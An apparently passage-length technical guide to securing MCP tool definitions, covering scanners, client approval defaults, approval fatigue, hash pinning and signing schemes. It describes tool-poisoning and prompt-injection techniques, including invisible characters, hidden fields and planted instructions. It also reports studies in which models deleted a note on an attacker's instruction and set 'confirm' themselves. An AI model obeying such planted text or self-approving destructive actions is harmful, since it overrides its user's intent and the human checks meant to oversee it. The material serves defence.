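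A more elaborate rule set is not necessarily better. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's scanner in offline mode with ten sets of rules on 1,907 sessions with MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its alarms were practically useless for telling them apart. The test is somewhat unfair to the scanner, because some attacks changed only the server's code, which checking the definition cannot reveal.

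False alarms are hard to avoid because tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions. A keyword search can flag even a warning against injection. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, therefore exempts defensive wording from its search patterns, such as advice never to treat certain text as an instruction. Detectors built for other kinds of text can fail completely on tool descriptions. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a recent prompt-injection detector flagged every harmless one.

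Model-based scanners handle paraphrase better, but they still rely on the supplier's description of a tool. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's model-based scanner labelled tools unsafe for having powerful but legitimate functions, and missed real vulnerabilities in the code, which it had not read. Both types of scanner can miss unfamiliar attacks. Five scanners, including a model-based one, flagged none of the 22 tools in *OverServe* (2026).

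These results are much worse than those scanner developers sometimes report from their own small tests. Alfred and Bob planted 20 poisoned tools and caught all of them, with no false alarms on the 42 real tools that their own servers offered. Tests this small are imprecise, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would still raise no alarm on 42 harmless tools about one time in thirteen. The choice of attacks is a bigger problem, because planted attacks tend to resemble those the rules were written to find. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scan could miss a plainly worded attack with no web address and no obvious mention of a secret.

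A firm can reasonably use a scanner to hold back suspicious tools for closer reading, but a reviewer should still read the definitions of tools that pass the scan.

### Clients that do not ask

A person can review a tool call only if the client pauses and asks for approval before running it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what 41 popular open-source clients do by default when a model calls a destructive tool, meaning one that can do something hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending messages or moving money. Of these clients, 25 were finished applications and 16 were software kits for building agents. AI coding agents traced the path of a call through each client's code, and the researchers then ran several of the clients to check the results.

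Seven clients, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked for approval before ordinary calls. One used the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask, and another used a language model. The remaining 32, all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 applications, had no approval step by default. They included Cline, whose dialog Huang and colleagues had examined a year earlier.

A server can also request confirmation itself by sending a question that the client relays to the user, but Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation. One database server requests confirmation before deleting an entire database, but if the client cannot relay the question, the server deletes the database anyway. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, the call ran without any enforced human approval in 60.7% of pairs.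 The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven commercial products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation.

In another test, a user asked an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes that the tool returned contained an attacker's planted instruction to delete another. Four inexpensive models carried out the second deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. A confirmation that the model can give is no substitute for a person's approval. One version of the server required the argument `confirm` to be true for a deletion, and models supplied it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts at the unwanted deletion, although the planted instruction had not mentioned it.

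If every client asked about each tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. This estimate assumes honest servers. The change would also bring many needless questions. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share that triggers a question in the applications would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many requests for approval stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best measurement so far comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after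 50 or more requests.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But reviewing was their whole task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task and saw one dangerous request among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. Still, they weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

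Many users get so many approval requests that they turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of file problems with AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made clear what approving it would do. A client can add to the problem by treating frequent approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

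Anthropic's answer is an automated check of each action, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. In August 2026 the company made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic has an interest in a favourable comparison, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. A bigger limitation for tool definitions is that the commands in the test were clearly dangerous. A customer's name in a currency converter's `note` field is a much less obvious error, and a firm cannot infer from the 89% how often the check would stop it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

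Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often and describe more fully what will happen. A definition review has the same advantages if the client asks once per tool and shows the whole definition, although none of these studies measured that case. Reviewing 100 call requests a day would take 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, the time that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed with the best view. A firm does better to put most of its effort into reviewing tools before admitting them, and to reserve call reviews for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to a new recipient.

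### Reviewing `convert_currency`

For the bookkeeper's firm, a review of the currency converter could go through the following points.

1. Compare the approval view with what the client gives the model. Here the model receives the name, the description and the input schema, while the client uses the title and `readOnlyHint`. The reviewer needs all five.

2. Look for placeholders, cut-off text and outside references. The definition has none. If a placeholder appeared in such a simple tool, the firm should reject it and ask the supplier for an explanation.

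3. Read every sentence as an instruction to the model. The description states what the tool does, and the argument descriptions explain what to enter. None of them mentions another tool, a file or the conversation.

4. Ask whether the job needs each argument. A conversion needs an amount and two currencies. The careless supplier's `note` would fail here, however politely its description was worded.

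5. Check what each argument can hold. `amount` accepts only a number, but `from` and `to` accept text of any length, so a model could put a customer's name in either. The supplier should restrict both to three capital letters or to a list of currency codes.

6. Check defaults, permitted values and extra arguments. There are no defaults or lists of values, and `additionalProperties` is false. That line protects the firm only if the client checks each call against the schema before sending it.

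7. Treat the annotations as claims. `readOnlyHint` may be accurate, but a read-only tool can still receive confidential data, so the hint is no reason to skip a call review.

8. Read the definition beside those of the other tools. Nothing in it changes how the model should use `read_invoices`. The two tools together do allow invoice amounts to reach the currency company, and the firm has to decide whether it accepts that.

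9. Decide what the call view must show. The bookkeeper should see the receiving company and all three values in full. A request to send 4200, "USD" and "EUR" takes a few seconds to judge, and any additional text would stand out.

The firm can admit the tool once the supplier has restricted `from` and `to`, or once its own client enforces the same limits.

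## Pinning a tool definition with a hash

The firm reviewed the definition of `convert_currency` as it stood on one day, but the server can send a different one later. A client can detect the change with a pin, which is a stored hash of the approved definition. Shaikh and Montaruli write that even a minimal defence in an agent framework would need, among other things, to store and compare such hashes.

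### The algorithm

1. Fetch the raw definition. The client keeps the JSON text that the server sent, before any library converts it into other data types.
2. Put it in canonical form, one fixed way of writing a definition, so that differences without meaning disappear.
3. Hash the canonical form, for example with SHA-256.
4. Store the hash with the approval, once a person has reviewed the definition.
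5. Compare before use. Each time the server sends its list again, the client repeats the first three steps for every tool and compares the results with the stored hashes.
6. Block on a mismatch. The client keeps the new definition away from the model, refuses calls to the tool and shows a person what changed. It treats a tool that has no pin in the same way.

The hash comparison has to happen before the definition enters the model's context. A check when the model proposes a call would be too late, because some poisoned tools do harm without being called.

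Hashing each tool separately works better than hashing the whole list, because a change to one tool doesn't disable the others and the order of the list doesn't matter. The July 2026 revision of MCP only recommends that servers keep this order constant, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. If two tools in a list have the same name, jkelly-dev1's program rejects the entire list, which is sensible because a pin stored under that name could belong to either tool.

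### Pinning `convert_currency`

Suppose the supplier has restricted `from` and `to` to three capital letters, and the firm has approved the result. A week later the supplier moves to new server software that writes the keys of each object in a different order. The `amount` argument shows the effect:

```text
Approved:   "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount to convert" }
New:        "amount": { "description": "Amount to convert", "type": "number" }
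Canonical:  "amount":{"description":"Amount to convert","type":"number"}
```

The first two lines would have different hashes, so the client would block a tool whose meaning had not changed. Sorting the keys and removing the spaces between elements turns both into the third line. Doing this throughout the definition keeps the canonical hash the same, so the tool remains available.

Suppose the supplier adds one sentence to the description: "Rates now include the Kenyan shilling." Sorting does not remove the sentence, so the canonical form changes, SHA-256 gives an unrelated value and the client blocks the tool. The client would also block the tool if the added sentence were a request for the customer's name. The hash shows only that the definition changed, so a person or a separate rule has to determine whether the change matters.

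Programmers often keep hashes of accepted components in a lock file, which they store alongside a project's code. An entry for the converter could look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "https://mcp.currency.example",
  "transport": "http",
  "tool": "convert_currency",
  "hash": "sha256:<64 hexadecimal characters>",
  "canonicalForm": "RFC 8785",
  "omittedFields": [],
  "approvedBy": "office manager",
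  "approvedAt": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
  "definitionFile": "approved/convert_currency.json"
}
```

No standard prescribes this layout. The server's address comes from the client's own configuration, since any server can report any name. The entry lists the hash function, the canonical form and any omitted fields because another program could not reproduce the hash without them. The last line points to a full copy of the approved definition, which lets the client show a reviewer the exact words that changed. The client could also compare the texts directly, but the hash is shorter and easier to share.

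A hash can also help with later audits. *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) describes software that writes the definition's hash into its record of each decision to allow a call, deny it or send it for approval, so an auditor can tell which definition the decision was based on.

Anyone who can edit the lock file can approve a tool, and coding agents often have permission to edit every file in a project. The firm should either keep the lock file where its agents cannot write or require a person to accept each change to it.

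### Which fields to hash and how to normalise them

Let *c(d)* be the canonical form of a definition *d*, and *H* the hash function. The client accepts a later definition *d′* if *H(c(d′)) = H(c(d))*. Since nobody can feasibly produce two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, this amounts to *c(d′) = c(d)*. The client therefore accepts a definition that differs only in what *c* discards, whether that is a whole field or a single invisible character.

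A developer designing *c* chooses which fields to include and how far to normalise their text. jkelly-dev1 measured the effects of both choices with 20 pinning policies, which combined four sets of fields with five kinds of normalisation.

Eight of the test changes were harmful:

- a rewritten description
- invisible characters that make the screen show a description in a different order from the one the model reads
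- a misleading title
- a read-only label on a tool that changes things
- a wider input schema
- a marker that copies an argument into a message header
- an instruction in an unknown field
- an edit to an outside document that the schema refers to

Three more were harmless. One reordered keys, one rearranged shared parts of a schema without affecting which arguments it accepts, and one changed only the spacing of a description.

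Each cell in the table shows the number of harmful changes caught, out of 8, followed by the number of false alarms, out of 3.

| Fields in the hash | As received | Keys sorted | Keys sorted, text folded | Keys sorted, references resolved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Name and description | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| All fields that MCP defines | 6, 3 | 6, 2 | 5, 1 | 6, 1 | 5, 0 |
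| Whole object as received | 7, 3 | 7, 2 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 | 6, 0 |

A pin on the name and description with folded text caught only one of the eight harmful changes, but it would seem to work perfectly in daily use because it raised no false alarms. Hashing the whole object caught seven, and with sorted keys and resolved references it raised only one false alarm, for a change in spacing.

These proportions are exact for eleven changes to five tools, but they don't estimate how often a pin would detect a real attack. jkelly-dev1 chose many of the changes because a review of the description would miss them. In Shaikh and Montaruli's attack collection, more than half of the scenarios put the instruction in the description, where even a narrow pin would detect it if someone added it later. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at individual scores. In this test, adding fields never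 reduced detection, and a client can hash the entire object as easily as part of it.

Some servers may put a value that changes with every release, such as a build number, in the free-form `_meta` field. A client that hashes the whole definition would then block the tool at each release. The client can leave that one key out of the hash after checking that neither it nor the model uses the key, and should record the exception in the lock file. Hashing everything except named exceptions is safer than hashing a short list of fields, because the pin then also covers any fields MCP adds later.

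### Sorting keys and folding text

Normalising a definition before hashing it involves more than one operation. jkelly-dev1's grid shows why developers should treat these operations separately, although they often speak of them as one.

The JSON standard treats an object's keys as unordered, so a program reads two differently ordered versions as the same object. Sorting the keys keeps every key and value. None of the harmful changes involved only reordering, so sorting removed a false alarm without hiding an attack. References within the same schema can be resolved for a similar reason. If one schema defines an argument in place and another refers to an identical definition further down, both accept the same calls, and the canonical form can write out the definition in each case.

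A schema can refer to itself, so the program has to stop expanding references at some depth. If it replaced everything below that point with a fixed marker, a supplier could hide changes there, and jkelly-dev1 includes a test against this mistake. Lists should keep their order, because an item's position can carry meaning. One program may also write 1.0 where another writes 1. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) specifies such details, so a developer who follows it gets the same result in any programming language. A client should also refuse an object that contains the same key twice, because two programs may choose different values for that key.

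Text folding changes the content, so two different texts can have the same hash. jkelly-dev1's version deletes zero-width characters, reduces runs of spaces to one and applies Unicode NFKC normalization, which replaces special forms of characters with ordinary ones. One of the harmful changes consisted only of invisible characters that folding deletes, so the pin still matched even though the model would have received a different text. Folding did remove the false alarm about spacing.

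NFKC does not solve the problem people tend to adopt it for, which is letters that look alike. It leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a". It converts full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones, so a supplier could switch between those forms without changing the normalized text's hash. An exact hash catches both substitutions, because the characters differ even when a person cannot see the difference.

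Strictly speaking, a new key order also reaches the model, because the model reads the definition as text. A client can prevent this by giving the model its stored copy of the approved definition when the hashes match, instead of the copy that just arrived. Differences that the canonical form ignores then never enter the context. Even folding would then be fairly safe, though there would be less reason to use it.

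Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a tool that takes pinning further by writing the definitions into source files, which developers keep under version control. The application uses those files but still sends its calls to the original server, so a changed description cannot reach the model. But developers will not learn of the change unless they compare the files with the server's current definitions, and calls will start to fail if the supplier adds a required argument.

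### Fields that a software kit drops

Hashing the whole object caught one change that hashing all the defined fields missed, the instruction in an unknown field. A client can miss this change even if its developer intends to hash everything. The official Python kit for MCP turns each definition into an object with a fixed set of fields and silently discards any others at the top level. If the client hashes this object, adding an unknown field doesn't change the hash. jkelly-dev1 had to bypass the kit's usual function for listing tools to read the original text.

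The match is harmless if the whole client works from the reduced object, because the extra field never reaches the model. It is dangerous when one program checks the pin and another uses the definition. A firm might run a gateway that checks hashes with the Python kit but forwards the original text to a client that passes every field to the model. The firm might also update its kit to a version that keeps a field the old one dropped. Text that the supplier had planted months earlier would then appear in the context, even though the server had changed nothing. Hashing the text as it arrived avoids both problems.

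Servers built with the official kit cannot send unknown fields, so jkelly-dev1 wrote the hostile test server's messages by hand. An attacker could easily do the same.

### Remote documents and other outside content

All 20 policies missed the edit to an outside document, because the definition contains only the document's address, which stays the same. If the converter's schema took its rule for currency codes from a file on the supplier's website, no choice of fields or normalisation would let the hash detect a change to that rule.

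The firm can refuse such a definition. Alternatively, someone can fetch and hash the document during the review, and the client can use that copy from then on. Refusing is easier for a small firm, because fetching means keeping track of another company's documents. Icons pose a milder version of the problem. If a definition gives only an icon's address, the supplier can replace the picture without changing the hash.

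The same definition can also behave differently depending on how the client connects to the server. The keyword `x-mcp-header` has no effect when the server runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output. If the firm later reaches the same server over HTTP, its client starts copying the marked argument into a header that proxies can read. jkelly-dev1 mentions this case but did not measure it. The example lock-file entry records the transport so that a client can ask for a new review when the transport changes.

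### Lists that vary with the user

MCP allows a server to offer different tools to different users. The currency company might offer `convert_currency` to everyone and `set_margin` only to administrators. Pinning each tool separately handles this, because a missing tool doesn't count as a changed one, and a tool that appears for the first time has no pin and stays blocked.

A fingerprint of the entire catalogue causes more trouble. EDITED, a retail data company, publishes one for its server. Its *Versioning & breaking changes* explains that every customer gets the same value, whatever their key permits, so the value can change because of a tool that a particular customer cannot use. EDITED also shortens the value to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits. That is long enough to detect ordinary updates, as intended, but too short for a pin against a malicious supplier. An ordinary computer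 can try about four billion variants, which would give the supplier a fair chance of finding a harmless and a harmful text with the same value.

Pinning is harder when a server sends different definitions under the same name. For example, paying customers might get a version of `convert_currency` with an extra `date` argument for historical rates. If a firm has both free and paid accounts but stores only one hash, one group of its users will always see a mismatch. The firm needs to review each variant and store a separate hash for it.

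A shared lock file protects against a server that sends different definitions to different users. A malicious server could send a clean definition to the manager who reviews it and a poisoned one to the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper's client created its own pin, it would have no earlier hash to compare and would pin the poisoned text. With the shared lock file, it would detect that its definition differed from the one the manager approved.

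Definitions that change over time can also cause needless hash mismatches. If the converter's schema listed every supported currency, the hash would change whenever the supplier added one, but a rule requiring a code of three capital letters would stay the same. Suppliers can avoid this problem by putting changing information, such as today's rates or an exact expiry time, in the tool's results rather than its definition.

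### Trust on first use

A pin needs an initial version to compare later ones against. Some software accepts whatever it receives on first contact and flags only changes after that, which is called trust on first use. For example, SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, remembers a machine's key after the first connection and warns if a different one appears.

If a tool description is already poisoned when the client first pins it, the client stores the hash of the poisoned text, and later checks confirm only that the text hasn't changed. As jkelly-dev1 puts it, pinning turns an open-ended problem into a single decision about trust, but someone still has to make that decision. A person should therefore review each definition before its hash is pinned, and the client should refuse to use any unreviewed tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a gateway that controls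 MCP traffic, rejects automatic pinning on first sight as a security risk and requires an administrator to approve each new hash.

A client also treats a tool as new whenever it has no stored hash for it, as on a new employee's laptop, on a rebuilt server or after someone deletes the settings folder. If the client pins automatically, it will then accept whatever definition the supplier is sending. A lock file kept with the project avoids this.

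The firm cannot get a trustworthy first hash from the MCP registry, the public catalogue of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 registered servers, but could not determine whether any tool definition had changed, because the registry does not keep versions of them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that registries publish a hash of each server's tool schemas. A client could then check on first contact whether it was receiving the published version, though that version could be poisoned.

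### What a match proves

A matching hash proves that the hashed part of the definition has not changed since approval, apart from differences that the canonical form ignores. It does not prove that the definition is safe, and it does not cover the program that carries out the calls.

Changing only that program is a realistic method of attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tests its detection methods on 82 maliciously altered MCP servers. Of these, 52 served a tool list that was byte-for-byte identical to the original, so no pin on the definitions could have detected them. Some secretly logged requests, and others read password files during otherwise normal calls. Because the researchers chose which attacks to include, the proportion doesn't show how real attackers divide their efforts, but an attacker who knows that a client checks hashes has good reason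 to leave the definition unchanged.

Pinning still blocks an easy and flexible attack, in which an approved supplier sends the model any instruction at any time by changing the tool definition. With a sound pin on the whole definition, the supplier has to get the instruction past a reviewer or deliver it another way, such as in the tool's results.

### How often a pin asks for attention

A strict pin requires a new approval after every edit to a definition, and suppliers edit their definitions often. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared the tools in successive releases of 39 public server packages, using 604 releases published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found that a pin on the full definition would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to descriptions or titles only.

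The burden was very uneven. The MCP project's own reference servers caused 109 requests over 337 updates, about one for every three. Popular servers from other suppliers caused 1,895 over 228 updates, more than eight per update. These servers can have dozens of tools, and a client could reduce the interruptions by showing all the changes from one update in a single review, although the reviewer would still have to read the changed text.

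Pinning only the input schema would cut the number to 1,197, but a firm that did this would miss 807 changes to text, where most of the known poisoning attacks put their instructions. Rules that let certain changes through are a better way to save work than leaving the description out of the hash.

### Current implementations

The best-known early implementation, since removed, was the "tool pinning" feature of mcp-scan, a scanner that Invariant Labs announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan*. It was meant to detect changes to tools after installation. Ameur and colleagues examined the code and found that it hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when a test server widened a tool's input schema. It also used MD5, an old hash function for which researchers have long been able to construct two inputs with the same hash. Version 0.4.6 removed pinning. The security company Snyk now maintains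 the program as Agent Scan, and its May 2026 feature list includes prompt injection, malware and other threats, but not pinning. A firm that installed mcp-scan in 2025 for this feature may have lost it through an ordinary update.

The programs that offer pinning today differ in what they hash and in how they respond.

| Implementation | What it hashes | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan, up to version 0.4.5 | Description | Warning |
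| Vercel AI SDK | Description, input schema, title | The application decides |
| Microsoft's gateway specification | Description and input schema, separately | Critical alert |
| mcpseal 0.1.4 | Name, description, input schema | Blocks the definition |

Vercel's AI SDK is a software kit for building AI applications. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page describes one function that computes a fingerprint for each tool and another that lists the differences between two sets of fingerprints. Developers have to add both functions themselves, store the approved fingerprints, and write the code that blocks a changed tool.

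The fingerprint leaves out the annotations. Another example on the same page shows an approval policy that lets a tool run without asking the user if the server has marked it as read-only. If a developer used both examples unchanged, then after approval a server could set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes records. The fingerprint would stay the same, and the application would stop asking for permission. Hashing the annotations as well would close this gap, and so would a policy that ignored the server's label.

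Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for software that sits between agents and MCP servers. Its scanner stores separate SHA-256 hashes of a tool's description and input schema, which makes it easy for a reviewer to see which one changed. If either hash differs, the scanner must raise an alert of the highest severity and update the version of the stored fingerprint. If an implementer took this to mean replacing the old hashes with the new ones, the scanner would raise one alert, and the changed tool would then pass every later check without anyone having approved it.

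A second component in the same draft, the "drift detector", treats changes differently. It gives a changed description the lowest severity, on the grounds that such a change does not break anything. If it has no earlier snapshot of a server, it adopts the current one and reports no change, which is trust on first use. The draft prescribes the same response when the comparison fails, although its general rule is that every component must deny access on an error. These choices suit a tool for monitoring compatibility, but they would leave a firm that relied on the detector for security poorly protected against poisoned descriptions.

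The small open-source program *mcpseal* comes closest to the algorithm above. One command starts every server configured in the user's client, hashes the tools and writes the results to a lock file. A proxy then checks each definition a server sends against the lock file and stops any changed definition from reaching the client. The user can inspect the difference and approve the new version.

Its initial command pins whatever the servers send, so the user has to review the definitions before running it. The documented comparison shows the old and new descriptions, which would be identical if only the schema had changed. The hash does not include titles or annotations. Another library, ai-tool-guard's *MCP* module, has the opposite weakness to mcp-scan because its pinning function takes a tool's name and schema but not the description.

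### SEP-1766

SEP-1766, a proposal to change MCP, would require every server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each of its tools. MCP Hangar's developers implemented it early, expecting the MCP project to adopt it, and recorded on 1 May 2026 that it was still an open proposal.

SEP-1766 has not become part of the standard, and the Model Context Protocol's official index of proposals did not list it on 28 November 2026. Its absence from the index does not show that anyone rejected it. *PR-Based SEP Workflow*, by Cooper and Soria Parra, describes how the project moved its proposals from GitHub discussion threads to files in a repository. SEP-1766 has a lower number than the proposal for that move, so it probably began as a thread that nobody transferred.

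A hash supplied by the server would give only limited protection against a malicious supplier. A server that changes a definition can publish a new hash for it, or send the old hash with the new text. To detect a change, the client would still have to compute the hash itself and compare it with the one it stored at approval.

A common canonical form would be more useful. mcpseal and Vercel's AI SDK hash different fields of the same definition, so their hashes cannot match even when the server sends both the same text. With a common form, the firm could compare its hash of `convert_currency` with one from another customer or an independent reviewer, and find out before first approving the tool whether the currency company had sent them both the same definition.

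## Signing a tool definition and identifying its publisher

Two customers can compare hashes to check whether they received the same definition of `convert_currency`, but the hashes don't identify who wrote it. A pin lets the firm check that a definition is the one it approved. The firm can use a signature to check that the holder of a particular key vouched for a definition, even one that nobody there has seen before.

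A pin works without any help from the supplier and is enough while the definition stays the same, but it is less useful when the supplier publishes an update. Suppose the currency company adds a `date` argument for historical rates, and 5,000 customers' clients report a mismatch. The pins cannot show whether the company made the change or an intruder on its server did. If the company signs its definitions on a separate machine that the intruder cannot reach, a valid signature shows that the change came from the company. Each customer still has to decide whether to accept the new argument. A new customer, who has no pin yet, can check the signature too.

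The encrypted connection to a web server doesn't replace the signature. The server's certificate shows that the client reached the domain in the address, which is still true after someone breaks into the server. A signature also stays with the definition when a gateway or registry passes it on.

### What MCP requires today

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require publishers to sign tool definitions or clients to verify signatures. The protocol's overview describes an authorization framework for HTTP connections, which controls who may use a server but does not identify who wrote its tool definitions.

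Misidentifying a server can cause harm because clients may rely on annotations from servers they trust. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a client that automatically approves a tool if a trusted server has marked it read-only. An impostor that passed for that server could get its own tools approved by marking them read-only.

*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports that many developers add their own signatures or other authentication. A private format helps only the clients that support it, so several researchers have proposed shared formats.

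### ETDI

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) presents an extension called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The paper uses "tool poisoning" to mean a malicious tool posing as a trusted one, so its claim to prevent tool poisoning does not cover hidden instructions from the genuine publisher.

1. The publisher generates a key pair. Clients get the public key with their software, from a trusted registry or through a certificate system.
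2. The publisher adds a version number and a list of required permissions to the usual name, description and schemas. It can also include a hash of the interface specification of the service behind the tool, so that a change there requires a new version.
3. The publisher signs the whole definition.
4. The client verifies the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block calls.
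5. On first contact, the client asks the user to approve the tool and its permissions. It then stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
6. The client asks again if the version number rises, or if the content changes under the same number.

The last step means ETDI contains a pin as well as a signature. If the content changes under an old version number but the signature is valid, someone with the publisher's key must have signed the new text.

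An extended version of ETDI uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to a service. An identity provider issues a signed token that specifies the tool, its version and the permissions it may use. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, and a provider can revoke a token after a compromise. Clients don't have to manage a separate key for every publisher, but a mistake by one provider can affect many tools.

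ETDI is a design with demonstration code. Bhatt and colleagues report no trials against attacks and no timing measurements. They say that the approval requests need careful design but did not test them on users.

### MCPS

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer for MCP. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and version 01 is dated 21 August 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. The IETF's record for the March version lists *MCPS* as an individual draft, so it has no official standing as a standard.

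MCPS uses signatures for both tool definitions and messages. To sign a definition, the author puts the name, description, input schema and, optionally, the author's web origin into the canonical JSON form of RFC 8785. A web origin is the part of an address that identifies a site, such as `https://mcp.currency.example`. For each message, the sender signs a hash of the content, a timestamp, a random number and the identifier of its "passport", a credential that links a public key to a web origin. Any organisation can run a "trust authority" that issues passports.

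The draft's signing procedure leaves out the tool's title, output schema, annotations and icons, although the abstract describes the signature as covering the full tool object. A server could therefore change any of these fields, including the `readOnlyHint` annotation, without invalidating the signature. A firm that used MCPS would still need to pin the whole definition.

Clients and servers can adopt the scheme gradually through five trust levels.

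| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| L0 | None. Passports that their holders signed themselves always count as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages, and a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | The same, but the verifier must trust the authority |
| L3 | Also valid signatures on tool definitions, and a check by the authority that the holder controls the web origin |
| L4 | Also authentication of both sides, live revocation checks and a security audit by the authority |

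MCPS requires signed tool definitions only at L3, so a supplier can truthfully claim to support it without signing any. The meaning of L1 is unclear because another rule in the draft treats a passport as L0 if the verifier cannot trace it to an authority it trusts.

MCPS also protects against replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. By default, the recipient rejects messages more than five minutes old, with another minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks. It also rejects any message whose random number it has already seen. These checks stop someone from repeating a recorded payment request, but a server can still put an old signed definition into a new message.

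Software that doesn't support MCPS ignores the extra fields. An MCPS client that connects to a server without MCPS support either continues at L0 or disconnects, depending on the minimum level in its settings. The client and server agree on a level during MCP's opening handshake. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed that handshake more than three weeks before the draft's date, so version 01 does not work with the current protocol as written. Sharif could move the negotiation to the optional request for discovering a server's capabilities, which the Model Context Protocol announcement describes.

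Sharif counts 75 tests for the reference implementation in Node.js and 53 for the one in Python, but describes no experiment with attacks.

### Attested admission and AttestMCP

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) has the server publish a short signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement identifies the server and gives its clearance, the most sensitive data it may handle. The client checks the signature against a list of keys that its operator fixed in advance, and checks that the key's owner may vouch for that clearance. If the currency company's statement covers only public data, a client that classifies invoices as confidential refuses to use the server for them. Even after admitting a server, the client can call only the tools its operator has listed.

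The client refused all 27,025 altered tool names and all 14,378 forged statements that a small language model generated to attack this system. These results show that the software compares names exactly and verifies signatures correctly, but not how well the scheme protects users from an admitted server. The separately written attack tests were more informative because they revealed that an earlier version did not properly check that a statement belonged to the host presenting it.

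The signed statement does not include the tool definitions, so an admitted server can add hidden instructions to an allowed tool's description without invalidating the statement. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, in which a certificate lists the protocol features that a server may use, such as offering tools or asking the client's model to generate text. Each message also carries an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the recipient. The code shows the client that the message came from the server. A customer could not use it later to prove to anyone else what the supplier had sent, because the customer's client has the same key and could have computed the code itself.

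Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios, and the attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The test doesn't show how much certificates contributed, because AttestMCP also labels text by its origin and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers, and the researchers did not measure these parts separately. They also assumed that users would read every permission request carefully, and they used models from 2024.

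The paper reports that attacks crossing from one server to another succeeded in 8.7% of cases with AttestMCP. This figure is hard to explain because it is the same as the paper's result for forbidding all transfers between servers, whereas AttestMCP by default asks the user whether to allow them. The paper gives a success rate of 31.7% for that default setting.

The four schemes differ most in whether they protect the text that the model reads.

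| Scheme | What it authenticates | Does a changed description need a new signature? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | The definition, with its version and permissions | Yes | Demonstration code |
| MCPS | Part of the definition, and every message | Yes | Software tests |
| Attested admission | The server's identity and clearance | No | Software tests and generated forgeries |
| AttestMCP | The server's permitted features, and every message | No | Attack trials with 2024 models |

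### How a client learns which key to trust

Anyone can generate a key, so the client has to get the currency company's real public key by a route that an impostor does not control. If the server sends its public key with the definition, an impostor can replace both.

The bookkeeper's firm could ask the company for its key when they sign a contract and enter it in the client's settings. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for signed MCP definitions, supports this by letting an organisation list trusted keys in a local policy file. The client can then verify signatures without a network connection. Collecting keys this way is practical for ten suppliers but laborious for a thousand.

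An IETF draft on server discovery proposes that publishers instead put their keys in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Any client could then look up the key, but an attacker who gained control of the publisher's domain records could replace it.

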